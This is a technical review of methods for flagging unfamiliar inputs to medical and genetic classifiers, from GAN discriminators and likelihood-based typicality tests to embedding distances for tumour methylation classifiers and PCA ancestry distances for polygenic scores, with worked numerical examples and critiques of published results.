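A single extra class has to cover many unrelated things. *Does Your Medical Image Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Guha Roy and Ren, 2022) describes an alternative that gives each rare condition its own class and also trains the network on the overall distinction between common and rare. The classifier diagnosed 26 common conditions from photographs of skin diseases, and the contrast set contained 68 rare ones. The test used 65 other rare conditions that the network had never seen. The AUROC was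 0.756 with one extra class and 0.794 with the alternative. The gain was smaller, about 0.02, with three other ways of preparing the network.

This medical test is fairly realistic because the contrast set and the unfamiliar cases both came from real rare skin diseases. Still, the better method wrongly ranked the unfamiliar patient above the familiar one in about a fifth of pairs.

### GAN discriminators as novelty detectors

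Earlier researchers had found that GAN discriminators detect unfamiliar inputs poorly. Kong and Ramanan (2021) argue in *OpenGAN* that discriminators can do this well if developers stop training at the right moment. They saved copies of the discriminator during training, tested each on a small set of real outliers and kept the best, which usually came from the middle of training. Accuracy at telling real from synthetic examples did not predict how well a copy detected outliers. This matters for gGAN because Davi and Braga-Neto reported that kind of accuracy and had no outliers to help them choose a copy.

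Kong and Ramanan also applied the discriminator to embeddings instead of raw pixels. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents an input in one of a network's inner layers, and here that network was the classifier itself. They trained the classifier on 200 categories of photograph and used four other image collections as outliers. One collection was used to train or select the discriminator, and the rest were used to test it on outliers it had not seen.

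A plain discriminator trained on raw pixels, with real outliers and no generator, did badly. When its contrast set was one collection of photographs, its AUROC was 0.999 on that collection but 0.101 on handwritten digits, meaning it gave a digit a higher compatibility score than a familiar photograph about 90% of the time. Across the twelve tests where the unfamiliar images came from a different collection than the contrast set, its AUROC averaged 0.51, about the same as guessing. On embeddings, the average was 0.89. A GAN discriminator on embeddings reached 0.98, even though the researchers used outliers only to select a copy of it, not to train it.

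The 0.98 result is the best evidence for using a GAN discriminator as a safeguard, but the test was easy. Digits and house numbers look nothing like most photographs, and the researchers had to enlarge images from some collections, which may have left traces that a network could detect.

Their second, harder test was to find unfamiliar objects, such as pushchairs, in street photographs that also contained familiar ones. The GAN discriminator's AUROC fell to 0.709, slightly below the 0.721 from the classifier's own highest probability. A discriminator trained on real examples of unfamiliar objects reached 0.861, and adding synthetic examples raised this to 0.885.

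A genetic classifier's hardest cases are probably more like the street scenes, because a profile from an unfamiliar population or tumour type comes from the same laboratory in the same format and differs only in its biology. The image results can't give a false acceptance rate for SNP panels or methylation arrays, but they suggest that real outliers are more useful than a generator when the differences are subtle.

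### When the contrast set resembles what will arrive

The case for a discriminator is strongest when its developers know what kinds of unsuitable profile to expect. If the contrast set has the same distribution as the unsuitable profiles that will arrive, an ideal discriminator ranks suitable and unsuitable profiles at least as well as any other score that uses only the profile. If the stranger in the earlier example came from a population where 1% of people have the same profile, using people from that population as the contrast set would lower the stranger's score from 0.99 to 0.0001.

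Laboratories can anticipate some of these profiles. A brain tumour service can expect some normal tissue, including tissue from infants, and some tumours too rare to have their own class. It may not need many examples of these for training. In the street scenes, the full OpenGAN method reached an AUROC of 0.76 with outliers from 10 training images and 0.89 with outliers from 200. But those outliers came from the same collection as the test images, so they resembled the outliers in the test images unusually closely.

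The hospital's current patients can also serve as a realistic contrast set, which requires no diagnoses and no guess about who will come. Suppose that 5% of current patients come from the stranger's population and the rest resemble the training patients. Most patients' profiles are then nearly as common at the hospital as in the training data, and they score about 0.51. The stranger's profile scores 0.002. Here a score near 1/2 is reassuring, because the patient's profile is about as common in the training data as at the hospital.

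This method can find a group nobody thought of, but only after enough of its members have arrived, because the first patient from a new population has no counterpart in the contrast set. The hospital also has to score patients it left out of the discriminator's training, since the network may have memorised the others as "current".

The score is still a ratio, so it can also be low for patients who are well represented in the training data. If a group makes up 10% of 1,000 training patients and 30% of the hospital's current patients, its members score about 0.25, even though the classifier was trained on 100 of them.

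## Scores based on how probable a profile is

A discriminator's score compares two frequencies, so it can be high for a profile that is very rare in the training data. Density-based detection avoids this by using the training data alone. Developers use the training profiles to fit a statistical model that can assign a probability (or a density, for continuous measurements) to any possible profile. For each new patient's profile, the system computes the logarithm of this value, called the log-likelihood, and declines to predict if it is below a cut-off. Logarithms are convenient because they turn a product of many small probabilities into a sum.

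### Scoring a SNP panel

For a SNP panel, the simplest model needs only the allele frequencies in the training data. It assumes that each SNP follows Hardy-Weinberg proportions, the genotype shares that arise when people have children without regard to that SNP. It also assumes that the SNPs are independent of each other. If f_j is the frequency of the chosen version at SNP j, and x_j is the patient's count (0, 1 or 2), then

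log p(x) = Σ_j log[ c_j × f_j^(x_j) × (1 − f_j)^(2 − x_j) ]

Here c_j is 2 if the count is 1, because a single copy can come from either parent, and 1 otherwise.

Suppose three SNPs have allele frequencies of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1, and a patient has 1, 2 and 0 copies of those alleles. The three genotypes have probabilities of 0.42, 0.25 and 0.81. Their product is 0.085, so the log-likelihood is −2.46.

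For a panel the size of gGAN's, this score would need only 12 frequencies and no neural network. The stranger's profile, which got 0.99 from the ideal discriminator, had a frequency of one in a million in the training data. That gives it a log-likelihood of −13.8, compared with −3.9 for the typical profile, so a cut-off between the two would decline the stranger's profile and accept the typical one.

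If nobody in the training data carries a particular version, its estimated frequency is zero, and the system will refuse any patient with even one copy. Developers can prevent this by adding a small number to each count before estimating the frequencies.

The independence assumption can cause a worse error when the training population mixes different groups. Suppose half the training patients come from a group where all 12 SNPs have a frequency of 0.1, and half from a group where the frequency is 0.9. The pooled frequency is 0.5, so the model gives its highest probability to a person with exactly one copy at every SNP. In either group, only about one person in a billion has that profile. A better model would describe each group separately, or learn which versions people tend to inherit together.

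### When the most probable profile is foreign

Even a perfect model of the training data can fail. For example, suppose 12 independent SNPs each have a minor allele (the less common version) with a frequency of 0.1. At each SNP, 81% of people have no copies of the minor allele, 18% have one and 1% have two. The most probable profile has no minor alleles. Its probability is 0.81 to the power 12, or about 0.08, which gives a log-likelihood of −2.53, the highest of any profile.

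Suppose patients arrive from a population that lacks these minor alleles. They all have this profile, so they all get the highest score, while 92% of the training population score lower. If a tie counts as half a win, the AUROC is 0.04.

A density score misses patients who lack the usual variety, but it does catch patients who carry unusual alleles. A cut-off of −11 accepts about 95% of the training population, but it would accept only about 0.2% of a population in which the minor alleles had a frequency of 0.5.

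This happens because most people have a profile other than the most probable one. Sixty-six possible profiles have one copy at exactly two SNPs and none elsewhere. Each has a probability of only 0.004, but together they account for 26% of the training population, more than three times the share with the most probable profile.

With 12 SNPs, accepting these patients may be reasonable. Each has the same profile as 8% of the training population, so the classifier was trained on people with their profile, and the remaining danger is concept shift. This reasoning fails for larger panels. With 100 such SNPs, the average person carries 20 minor alleles and fewer than one in a billion carries none, yet the profile with none would still get the highest score. Software that records failed measurements as 0 would produce this profile if every measurement failed.

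Continuous measurements have the same problem. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) give the example of a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution in d dimensions. Its density is highest at the mean, but nearly all samples lie about √d standard deviations away from it. If the 10,000 methylation sites of the Heidelberg classifier varied independently in this way, a typical tumour would be 100 standard deviations from the average tumour. Real sites aren't independent, so the true figure will differ, but filling in a profile's missing values with averages would still improve its score.

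### Refusing profiles that are too probable

Nalisnick and colleagues proposed a typicality test, which rejects inputs whose log-likelihood is unusually high as well as those where it is unusually low. The average of −log p over the model's distribution is its entropy, H, which is 6.30 in the 12-SNP example. The test accepts a group of M profiles if

| (1/M) Σ_m −log p(x_m) − H | ≤ ε

To choose ε, the researchers set aside some in-distribution data before training the model. They then drew many groups of size M from those data and picked a value that 99% of the groups stayed within.

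For a single patient, the test does little to solve the SNP problem. The profile with no minor alleles has a −log p of 2.53, which is 3.78 below the entropy. The system refuses this profile only if ε is below 3.78, and it then refuses about 13% of the training population. That includes the 8% who have this profile, because no score computed from the profile alone can separate them from foreign patients who share it.

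Foreign patients are much easier to detect as a group than individually. The average of −log p over 25 training patients has a standard deviation of about 0.5, so a group of 25 foreign patients whose average differs from the entropy by 3.78 would stand out. A hospital could use such a test to learn that its patient population has changed, even if it couldn't tell which profiles to decline.

The experiments on images also show the value of testing samples in groups. Nalisnick and colleagues trained a model on CIFAR-10 that gave images of house numbers higher likelihoods than its own training photographs. A rule that refused only images with low likelihoods would have accepted the house numbers. The typicality test flagged 42% of pairs of house numbers and every group of ten, and it wrongly flagged about 1% of in-distribution groups.

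The test did badly where the likelihoods of the two kinds of image overlapped. It flagged only about 20% of groups of photographs from CIFAR-100, which are similar to the training photographs, even with 150 images in each group. In another experiment, with a different type of model trained on pictures of clothing, pictures of letters had almost exactly the same range of likelihoods as the clothing. The test flagged 1% of groups of 25 letters, which was below its 5% false alarm rate on clothing. Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge that this is a fundamental limit of any test that uses only the likelihood.

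*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) concludes that nobody had yet made typicality work for single samples in general. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) describes a later version, which measures how steeply the log-likelihood changes with small changes in the input, and reports better results on several benchmarks. Calculating this slope requires continuous inputs, so the method would suit methylation data better than SNP counts.

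### Bacteria discovered after the training data

Most tests of these methods use images. As Alom and colleagues note, researchers have largely left molecular data unexplored. An early exception was a 2019 study in which Ren and colleagues built a benchmark from bacterial DNA.

The researchers used ten genera (groups of related species) discovered before 2011, including *Salmonella* and *Staphylococcus*, as the in-distribution classes. Another 60 genera, discovered between 2011 and 2016, served as outliers for tuning the methods, and 60 discovered after 2016 served as outliers for the final test. The in-distribution test sequences came from new genomes of the original ten genera. The researchers cut all the genomes into fragments of 250 letters, a common length for sequencing machines. They split the data by year to imitate how a real classifier encounters new bacteria after its training.

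The density model was a neural network that predicts each DNA letter from the letters before it. The log-likelihood of a whole fragment is the sum of the log probabilities the model gives to the actual letters. This raw likelihood had an AUROC of only 0.626.

The reason was GC content, the share of DNA letters that are G or C rather than A or T. It ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria and strongly affected the likelihood. A fragment from an unknown genus could score well because it was rich in G and C, even if it had none of the patterns that distinguish the ten known genera.

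To correct for this, Ren and colleagues trained a second network, the background model, on altered copies of the training fragments. They replaced letters at random positions, usually 10–20% of them, which destroys most of the detailed patterns but leaves much of the overall composition. The new score is

log p(x) − log p₀(x)

where p is the original model and p₀ is the background model. If a fragment scores well only because of its GC content, both models give it a similar advantage, and the subtraction removes it. This depends on the two models capturing the general composition equally well.

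The main results were:

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Raw likelihood | 0.626 |
| Likelihood ratio, background trained on altered fragments | 0.732 |
| The same, with a penalty on large network weights in the background model | 0.755 |
| Classifier's highest probability | 0.634 |
| Average of 20 classifiers | 0.695 |
| Classifier's highest probability after rescaling (ODIN) | 0.697 |
| Discriminator trained against altered fragments | 0.635 |
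| Classifier with an extra class for altered fragments | 0.652 |
| Classifier trained to be undecided on altered fragments | 0.669 |

The likelihood ratio clearly performed best, but it still ranked an unknown genus above a known one in about a quarter of pairs. At a cut-off that classified 80% of one group correctly, it misclassified 47% of the other. Its errors were concentrated among genera genetically close to the ten known ones.

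The discriminator scored 0.635, which is surprising because an ideal discriminator trained on the same altered fragments would estimate the same ratio. Ren and colleagues suggest that the features that reveal an altered fragment may not help to recognise a new genus. A discriminator can succeed by finding any sign of random replacement, whereas each of the two density models has to predict the whole fragment. The comparison is imperfect because the discriminator also had a different network design.

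The likelihood ratio does not fix the problem in the 12-SNP example. Suppose the developers give each count a 10% chance of being replaced by one of the other two values. A count of 0 then has a probability of 0.81 under the original model and 0.74 under the background model, while counts of 1 and 2 are more common in the background. The profile with no minor alleles therefore still gets the highest score. Random replacement could destroy patterns across neighbouring letters in the bacterial fragments, but independent SNPs have no such patterns.

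Later results on this benchmark were mixed. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) used a larger network, trained first to fill in hidden letters and then to classify the ten genera. With a score based on distances between embeddings, it reached an AUROC of 0.775. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) found that the AUROC peaked at this figure early in training, then fell to 0.559 as the network became better at classifying bacteria. They applied the idea of the likelihood ratio to distances by subtracting a background distance from the original one, which gave an AUROC of 0.720 at the end of training. That is lower than the 0.755 from 2019, although the earlier method had the benefit of tuning on real outliers.

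*Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* also reports a much higher figure, 0.885, obtained by training a small additional network on a few fragments from each of the 60 test genera. A handful of examples can therefore help a lot once a laboratory has found a new genus, but the figure doesn't measure how well the system would detect a genus it had never encountered.

### The SWIF(r) Reliability Score

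Some classifiers already contain a density model, so adding a compatibility score takes almost no extra work. One example is SWIF(r), a classifier built to find parts of the human genome that natural selection has shaped. *Enabling interpretable machine learning for biological data with reliability scores*, published in PLOS Computational Biology in 2023, added the SWIF(r) Reliability Score (SRS).

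For each class, SWIF(r) learns how every measurement varies and how every pair of measurements varies together. It combines these into a likelihood for a new profile with n measurements:

L(class) = Σ_j [ f(x_j | class) × Π_(i≠j) f(x_i | x_j, class) ]

Each term of the sum starts with one measurement, x_j, and multiplies its density by the density of every other measurement given x_j. The model therefore captures correlations between pairs, unlike the Hardy-Weinberg formula, but not patterns that involve three or more measurements at once. To classify a profile, SWIF(r) turns the likelihoods into probabilities that add up to 1. The SRS skips that step and takes the base-10 logarithm of the largest likelihood:

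SRS = log₁₀[ max over classes of L(class) ]

The researchers illustrate this with a single measurement that averages −1 in one class and 1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both. A patient with a value of 1 gets an SRS of 0.3. A patient with a value of 3 is almost certain to be assigned to the second class, but the SRS is −21 because 3 is ten standard deviations from that class's average. A value of 0 gives a 50% probability for each class and an SRS of −5 because neither class has members there. If the two classes had overlapped at 0, the probability would still be 50%, but the SRS would be high. The probability and the SRS together can therefore separate ambiguous patients from unfamiliar ones.

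Scores from different models aren't comparable, so each model needs its own cut-off. SWIF(r) also requires continuous measurements, so it can't use raw SNP counts. It works best with a small or moderate number of measurements.

SWIF(r) leaves missing measurements out of the sum and the products, which avoids the distortion from filling gaps with training averages. But profiles with different gaps then have likelihoods with different numbers of factors, so the same cut-off may be stricter for some profiles than for others.

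The tests of missing values used sites in the genome rather than patients. SWIF(r) was trained on simulated sites to distinguish a type of natural selection from neutral evolution, then applied to real sites from 1000 Genomes data. The 23 real sites with extremely low scores (an SRS below −16) all lacked the same two measurements, so missing data may explain much of their mismatch with the training data. In a separate test on simulated data, removing three useful measurements lowered the average SRS more than removing three that were pure noise. This makes the SRS a better filter than a simple limit on the number of missing values.

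The researchers tested SWIF(r) on an unseen class using seven measurements of seeds from three varieties of wheat. They trained it on two varieties at a time, with 35 seeds of each, and tested it on all three. SWIF(r) usually gave seeds of the missing variety a probability above 90% of belonging to one of the two training varieties. But the SRS values of these seeds were significantly lower than those of seeds from the training varieties, even when the missing variety's measurements fell between those of the other two. Standard outlier detectors distinguished the missing variety about as well.

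The test most relevant to clinics used the UK Biobank, a large British collection of health data. The researchers trained models to predict normal or elevated blood sugar from 22 non-genetic measurements, such as blood pressure, body mass index and cholesterol. They trained one model on men of European ancestry and tested it on women, and trained another on people of European ancestry and tested it on people of African ancestry. In both cases, the average SRS was significantly lower in the group the model had not been trained on.

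A difference in average scores can be highly statistically significant and still be of little use for individual patients. For people with normal blood sugar, the ancestry comparison had a p-value of about 10⁻²⁸, which, with 800 people in each group, corresponds to a gap of slightly more than half a standard deviation. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the AUROC is about 0.65. The same calculation gives about 0.59 for people with elevated blood sugar.

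The model labelled too many people of African ancestry as normal, so those with elevated blood sugar most needed the safeguard. In this group, the other measurements differed less between people with elevated and normal blood sugar than they did in the European group. A person with elevated blood sugar could therefore look like a typical healthy person from the training data and get a good SRS. The researchers acknowledge that the score cannot identify such errors. When they added people of African ancestry to the training data, accuracy improved only slightly for that group and fell for the European group.

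## Distances in the learned features of tumour classifiers

Density models become harder to fit as the number of measurements grows, and a methylation array makes hundreds of thousands. Developers can avoid much of this problem by using the learned features of an already trained classifier to measure how unfamiliar a profile is. A tumour classifier might reduce 50,000 methylation sites to an embedding of 500 numbers, which its last layers use to pick the tumour type. To build a compatibility score, the developers run the training profiles through the network and store their embeddings. The system then computes each new patient's embedding and measures how far it lies from the stored ones.

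Embeddings are suited to measuring distances between profiles because training favours differences between tumour types over irrelevant variation, but this also creates a risk. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) argues that when a network is trained on one kind of data, nearly all the variation in its embeddings can lie in the few directions that separate its classes. Common distance measures then give little weight to the directions that would reveal an unfamiliar input.

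### How to measure the distance

Suppose an embedding z has only two numbers. One tumour class has an average embedding of (10, 5), with a standard deviation of 2 in the first number and 0.5 in the second, and the two vary independently.

Mahalanobis distance counts standard deviations instead of raw units. If μ_c is the average embedding of class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how pairs of numbers vary together, the distance to the closest class is

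d(z) = min over c of √[(z − μ_c)^T Σ^(−1) (z − μ_c)]

A patient at (14, 5) is 4 units from the average, which is 2 standard deviations. A patient at (10, 7) is 2 units away, but that is 4 standard deviations, so the second patient gets the worse score. A simpler measure, the sum of squared distances, adds up the squared differences from the average of all the training embeddings without using Σ.

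The nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about the shape of a class. It is the average distance from z to the K closest training embeddings, z_(1) to z_(K):

d(z) = (1/K) Σ_i ‖z − z_(i)‖

Reconstruction error measures how far an embedding z is from a simple model's reconstruction of it. *Subspace Modeling for Fast Out-Of-Distribution and Anomaly Detection* (Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo, 2022) reduces z to fewer dimensions, maps it back to an approximation z′ and uses ‖z − z′‖ as the score. If the training embeddings vary in only 50 of 500 directions, the model can't rebuild any part of a new embedding that lies in the other 450.

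The one-dimensional subspace method measures an angle. For each class, the developers find the first singular vector v_c, which gives the direction of the line through the origin that best fits the class's training embeddings. The score is the smallest angle between z and any of these lines:

φ(z) = min over c of arccos(|z · v_c| / ‖z‖)

The angle ignores how long the embedding is, which can change the verdict completely:

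| Patient's embedding | Distance from the average | Mahalanobis distance | Angle to the class's line |
|---|---|---|---|
| (14, 5) | 4 | 2 | 6° |
| (10, 7) | 2 | 4 | 9° |
| (20, 10) | 11.2 | 11.2 | less than 1° |

The last patient is extremely unusual by either distance but almost perfectly typical by angle.

Zaeemzadeh, Bisagno and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Union of 1-Dimensional Subspaces*, designed the method for networks whose classes form lines. They trained the network so that each class's embeddings gather around a fixed direction at right angles to the others, which makes an unrelated embedding very unlikely to fall on one of the lines by chance. They also ran each image through 50 slightly different versions of the network and rejected it if none placed it close enough to a line. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar images, the angle had an AUROC of 0.952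 in an ordinary network. The training alone raised this to 0.959, the repeated runs alone to 0.963, and both together to 0.985.

### Brain tumours against sarcomas

Alom and colleagues at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital compared these measures on two public collections of methylation data. One has 1,086 samples in 65 classes, mostly sarcomas, which are cancers of bone and soft tissue. The other has 2,801 samples in 91 classes of brain tumour and control tissue. The team trained a network on each collection and used the other as OOD data.

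The researchers tried several settings and preferred 50,000 methylation sites with an embedding of 500 numbers. They set K to 5 for nearest neighbours and used ridge regression for reconstruction error. The regression predicts the embedding from itself with a penalty on large weights, which makes it worst at rebuilding directions in which the training embeddings hardly vary.

The table below uses figures from the paper's tables, which sometimes differ from its text. For example, Alom and colleagues give the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance for the sarcoma network as 0.607 in the text and 0.910 in the table. The "accepted" columns show the share of in-distribution samples accepted at a cut-off that lets through 5% of OOD samples.

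| Method | Sarcoma network: AUROC | Sarcomas accepted | Brain network: AUROC | Brain tumours accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional subspaces | 0.976 | 93% | 0.957 | 87% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.974 | 92% | 0.951 | 79% |
| Ridge reconstruction | 0.931 | 68% | 0.854 | 40% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.910 | 53% | 0.843 | 39% |
| Mahalanobis, normalised | 0.928 | – | 0.956 | – |
| Sum of squared distances | 0.905 | – | 0.854 | – |
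| Squared distances, normalised | 0.863 | – | 0.901 | – |

The "accepted" columns depend on an inference about which group the paper calls "positive". The paper reports a false positive rate of 4.08% in a test on six clinical samples. A rate among six samples must be a multiple of one sixth, so the false positives can't be clinical samples. The rate does match 10 of the 245 samples in the combined validation and test groups for sarcoma, so "positive" must mean OOD here. The 47% false positive rate for Mahalanobis distance also fits this reading, since it matches 61 of the 129 sarcomas in the test group. The table omits the rates for the last three methods because they don't fit these group sizes and may follow the opposite definition.

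The subspace method performed best in both directions, but it beat nearest neighbours by only 0.002 and 0.006, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. Normalised Mahalanobis distance came just as close to the subspace method on the brain network. The results support the idea that embeddings contain useful information about unfamiliar tumours more strongly than the idea that angles are the best way to extract it.

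Mahalanobis distance was at a disadvantage because a covariance matrix for 500 numbers has more than 125,000 separate entries, and the sarcoma network had only 832 training samples, an average of about 13 per class. Rare classes are a problem for nearest neighbours too. Koelsche, Schrimpf and colleagues assembled the sarcoma collection for *Sarcoma classification by DNA methylation profiling* (2021) and required only seven cases per class. After the St. Jude researchers set some cases aside for testing, a class that small would have had five or six left, barely enough to supply five neighbours.

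The subspace method might work better with the special training. Alom and colleagues describe an ordinary classifier and don't mention the fixed directions or repeated runs that Zaeemzadeh and colleagues used. The median score was 0.31 for training sarcomas and 0.73 for brain tumours. If these are angles in radians, a typical training sarcoma was 18° from the nearest line, whereas about 98% of familiar images were within 2° in the specially trained image network.

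Alom and colleagues cite as an advantage that the subspace method needs no OOD samples for training. However, they used OOD results to choose the number of sites and the size of the embedding, so the reported figures may be slightly optimistic. It is also unclear whether 500 numbers is the right embedding size, since another table in the paper gives the brain network an AUROC of 0.966 with 200 numbers and 0.957 with 500. Using all of the roughly 408,000 available sites lowered the AUROC to about 0.95 for the sarcoma network and 0.92 for the brain network. The researchers attribute this drop to uninformative sites, but they also used a differently shaped network for this test.

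### Could the array explain the separation?

According to Alom and colleagues, the brain tumours were profiled on the 450K array and the sarcomas on its successor, the EPIC. If so, a distance score, like a discriminator, could separate the two collections partly through differences between the arrays.

The study partly controls for this. Six categories occur in both collections, including schwannoma (a tumour of the nerve sheath), chordoma and Ewing sarcoma. The researchers treated these samples as in-distribution even when they came from the other collection. The sarcoma network gave low scores to the shared samples from the brain collection, which would have scored high if the array alone caused high scores.

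Results from the brain network are less reassuring. Brain tumours held out of training scored about the same as training ones (p = 0.18), but the shared samples from the sarcoma collection scored significantly higher (p ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁶), even though the network had been trained on those tumour types. The cause could be the array, the laboratory, or a real biological difference between, say, a schwannoma in the arm and one inside the skull.

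It is also unclear whether the networks were trained on the shared types. The appendix to Alom and colleagues' paper lists networks with 58 and 84 outputs, each seven fewer than the number of classes in its collection, without explanation. If the missing classes include the shared ones, those samples were not in-distribution and can't serve as the intended control. But the training, validation and test groups for sarcoma add up to 1,077, the full number of profiles that Koelsche and colleagues published, which suggests that nobody removed any samples.

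The array difference may be smaller than the St. Jude paper implies. Koelsche and colleagues used both 450K and EPIC arrays for the sarcomas and report ruling out array type as an explanation for their classes. Because the sarcoma data include both arrays, one could also test directly whether the brain network gives EPIC sarcomas higher scores than 450K sarcomas of the same type.

A larger limitation is that most of the comparison is far OOD. Sarcomas and brain tumours usually grow from different tissues in different parts of the body, and the pathologist normally knows where the sample came from. The test is still relevant to a few cases, such as a metastasis in the brain, but a brain tumour service more often encounters a newly recognised type that closely resembles a known one. Researchers could imitate that situation by removing one brain tumour class at a time, retraining the network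 and counting how many of the removed tumours it accepts. An AUROC of 0.957 against sarcomas gives little idea of how that test would turn out.

### The 33 misclassified clinical samples

The St. Jude researchers also applied the subspace score from their sarcoma network to the 33 misclassified samples, 14 of which the deployed classifier had scored above 0.9. The subspace score marked most of the 33 as unfamiliar. Their median score was 0.82 on the EPIC array and 0.83 on its newer version, EPICv2, far above the 0.31 of the training sarcomas and also above the 0.73 of the brain tumours. The AUROC was 0.973 on EPIC and 0.980 on EPICv2.

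This is the study's most clinically relevant result, because the score flagged samples that a confidence cut-off would have missed. But the result is based on very few patients. Even if the score had flagged all six EPICv2 samples, the exact 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would be 54% to 100%.

The choice of samples is a further problem. All 33 were known failures, and the in-distribution samples used for comparison appear to be the held-out sarcomas from the public collection. If St. Jude's own processing raises every score, samples from the hospital that the deployed classifier got right would also look unfamiliar, and this test wouldn't detect it. A fairer comparison would include correctly classified samples from the same laboratory and fix the cut-off in advance. The reported rates use whichever cut-off catches 95% of the clinical samples, which nobody could know before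 seeing them.

### Classifiers that can answer "unknown"

Many recent classifiers still rely on confidence. *crossNN is an explainable framework for cross-platform DNA methylation-based classification of tumors* (Yuan, Jugas and colleagues, 2025) uses a confidence cut-off of 0.4 for arrays and 0.2 for DNA sequencing. In 2,090 brain tumour samples, 98% of the predictions above the cut-off were correct. But the samples came from tumour types that the training classes covered, so this figure doesn't measure how the cut-offs handle unfamiliar types. crossNN connects its inputs directly to its outputs, so it has no inner layer whose embedding could be used to measure distances.

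A low confidence score does sometimes identify an unfamiliar tumour. *The dural angleioleiomyoma harbors frequent GJA4 mutation* describes seven cases of a rare tumour in the membrane around the brain. When the researchers ran them through the Heidelberg brain and sarcoma classifiers, only one had a confidence score above 0.9. Most also formed a separate group when the researchers mapped them alongside the sarcoma reference samples.

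A second classifier is not a dependable check on the first. *Enhancing the accuracy of molecular classification of pediatric CNS tumors* compares the Heidelberg classifier with one from the US National Institutes of Health on samples from 96 children, including 11 brain lesions that were not tumours. The two classifiers usually agreed, but they occasionally gave confident labels to the non-tumour lesions.

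Alom and colleagues write that no earlier work had addressed OOD detection for methylation arrays. But Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *SNUH methylation classifier for CNS tumors*, had already built a brain tumour classifier that can answer "unknown". They trained it on the same 2,801 samples and used OpenMax, a method that adjusts the softmax output according to distance. For each class k, OpenMax calculates r_k, which rises from 0 towards 1 as the patient moves away from the class's average. It then transfers that fraction of the class's probability p_k to "unknown":

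class k: p_k × (1 − r_k)

unknown: Σ_k p_k × r_k

Suppose softmax gives two classes 90% and 10%, but the patient is far from both, with r values of 0.7 and 0.5. The adjusted output is 27% for the first class, 5% for the second and 68% for "unknown". In the paper's formula, r_k falls with distance. This contradicts the written description, so the formula is probably a misprint. *cfMethylPre* applies the same method to a test that looks for cancer in DNA fragments from blood.

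Lee and colleagues tested their classifier by adding up to 485 sarcomas to a set of brain tumours. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of a class's cases the classifier finds and the share of its labels for that class that are correct. As they added sarcomas, F1 rose when they weighted all samples equally but fell when they weighted all classes equally. They conclude that the classifier is less reliable for rare tumour types when unfamiliar samples are present. The paper doesn't report how many sarcomas received a brain tumour label, the figure a clinic would most want.

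A second test included more near OOD cases. Lee and colleagues chose 193 brain tumours from their hospital that had been hard to diagnose, and their classifier called 105 of them unknown. They compared these results with those from version 11 of the Heidelberg classifier, which has the same 91 classes as theirs, and version 12.5, which has many more. Of the 105 unknown tumours, 48 matched types that only version 12.5 includes, so "unknown" was probably the right answer for those 48.

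For 40 of those 48, version 11's score was also low, so a confidence cut-off would have declined them without any distance calculation. The other eight are the best sign that the distance can catch profiles that the score misses. Another 15 of the 105 had no obvious explanation, although they lay outside the clusters of training samples in the researchers' plot. They may be unusual examples of known tumour types, or they may belong to types that nobody has described yet.

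## Genetic distance from the training population

Many of the differences between people's SNPs follow ancestry, so a laboratory can measure distance in inherited DNA directly from the SNPs, without the learned embeddings that a tumour classifier needs. Principal component analysis (PCA) summarises the SNP differences by giving each person a position on a map of genetic variation. A patient's distance from the centre of the training population on that map can serve as a compatibility score.

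### From SNPs to a distance

The calculation starts by putting all SNPs on the same scale. If a SNP's chosen version has frequency f in the training population, a patient's count becomes

x = (count − 2f) / √[2f(1 − f)]

Two copies of a genetic variant with frequency f = 0.3 have a standardized value of 2.2, while a single copy of a variant with f = 0.01 has a value of 7.0, so rare variants carry more weight.

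PCA then finds the weighted sum of these values that varies most across the training population. This is the first principal component. The second is the weighted sum that varies most while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on. When a population contains people of different ancestries, many SNPs vary together, so the first few components usually reflect ancestry.

To place a new patient, the laboratory applies the same weights to the patient's SNPs. The training population's centre is at zero on every component, so the distance is

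d = √(PC₁² + PC₂² + … + PC_J²)

A patient at 3 on one component and 4 on another is at a distance of 5.

In *Polygenic scoring accuracy varies across the genetic ancestry continuum*, Ding, Hou and colleagues (2023) used 20 components from 371,018 UK Biobank participants they classed as white British. They first removed some neighbouring SNPs, which people tend to inherit together, so that a few long stretches of DNA would not dominate the components.

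Components computed this way describe only the directions in which the training people vary. If those people all came from one uniform population, no component would necessarily point towards a population missing from the training data. This did little harm in the UK Biobank, where the tenth of test participants furthest from the training population were all in the Nigerian and Caribbean ancestry groups. A cohort as small as the 102 dengue patients from Recife would give much less reliable components. A laboratory with so few patients could compute the components from a large and diverse reference panel, then use them to measure each new patient's distance from its own training patients.

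### Why polygenic scores lose accuracy

The weights in a polygenic score usually come from a genome-wide association study, which tests SNPs across the genome for links with a trait. Those weights can be less useful in another population for several reasons.

Differences in allele frequency between populations change how much a SNP contributes to the variance of a genetic score. A SNP with weight β and allele frequency f adds 2f(1 − f)β² to that variance. If its frequency is 0.5 in the training population and 0.05 in another, its contribution is 81% smaller in the second population, where it does much less to distinguish one person from another.

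Linkage disequilibrium, the correlation between neighbouring variants, can differ between populations. It lets a SNP stand in for a nearby variant that affects the trait. If the correlation between the two is 0.9 in the training population, the SNP captures 81% of the other variant's variation. If the correlation is 0.3 in another population, the SNP captures 9%.

The causal variants themselves may also have different effects, because they interact with other genes or with the environment. Where living conditions vary more, genes may account for a smaller share of the differences between people.

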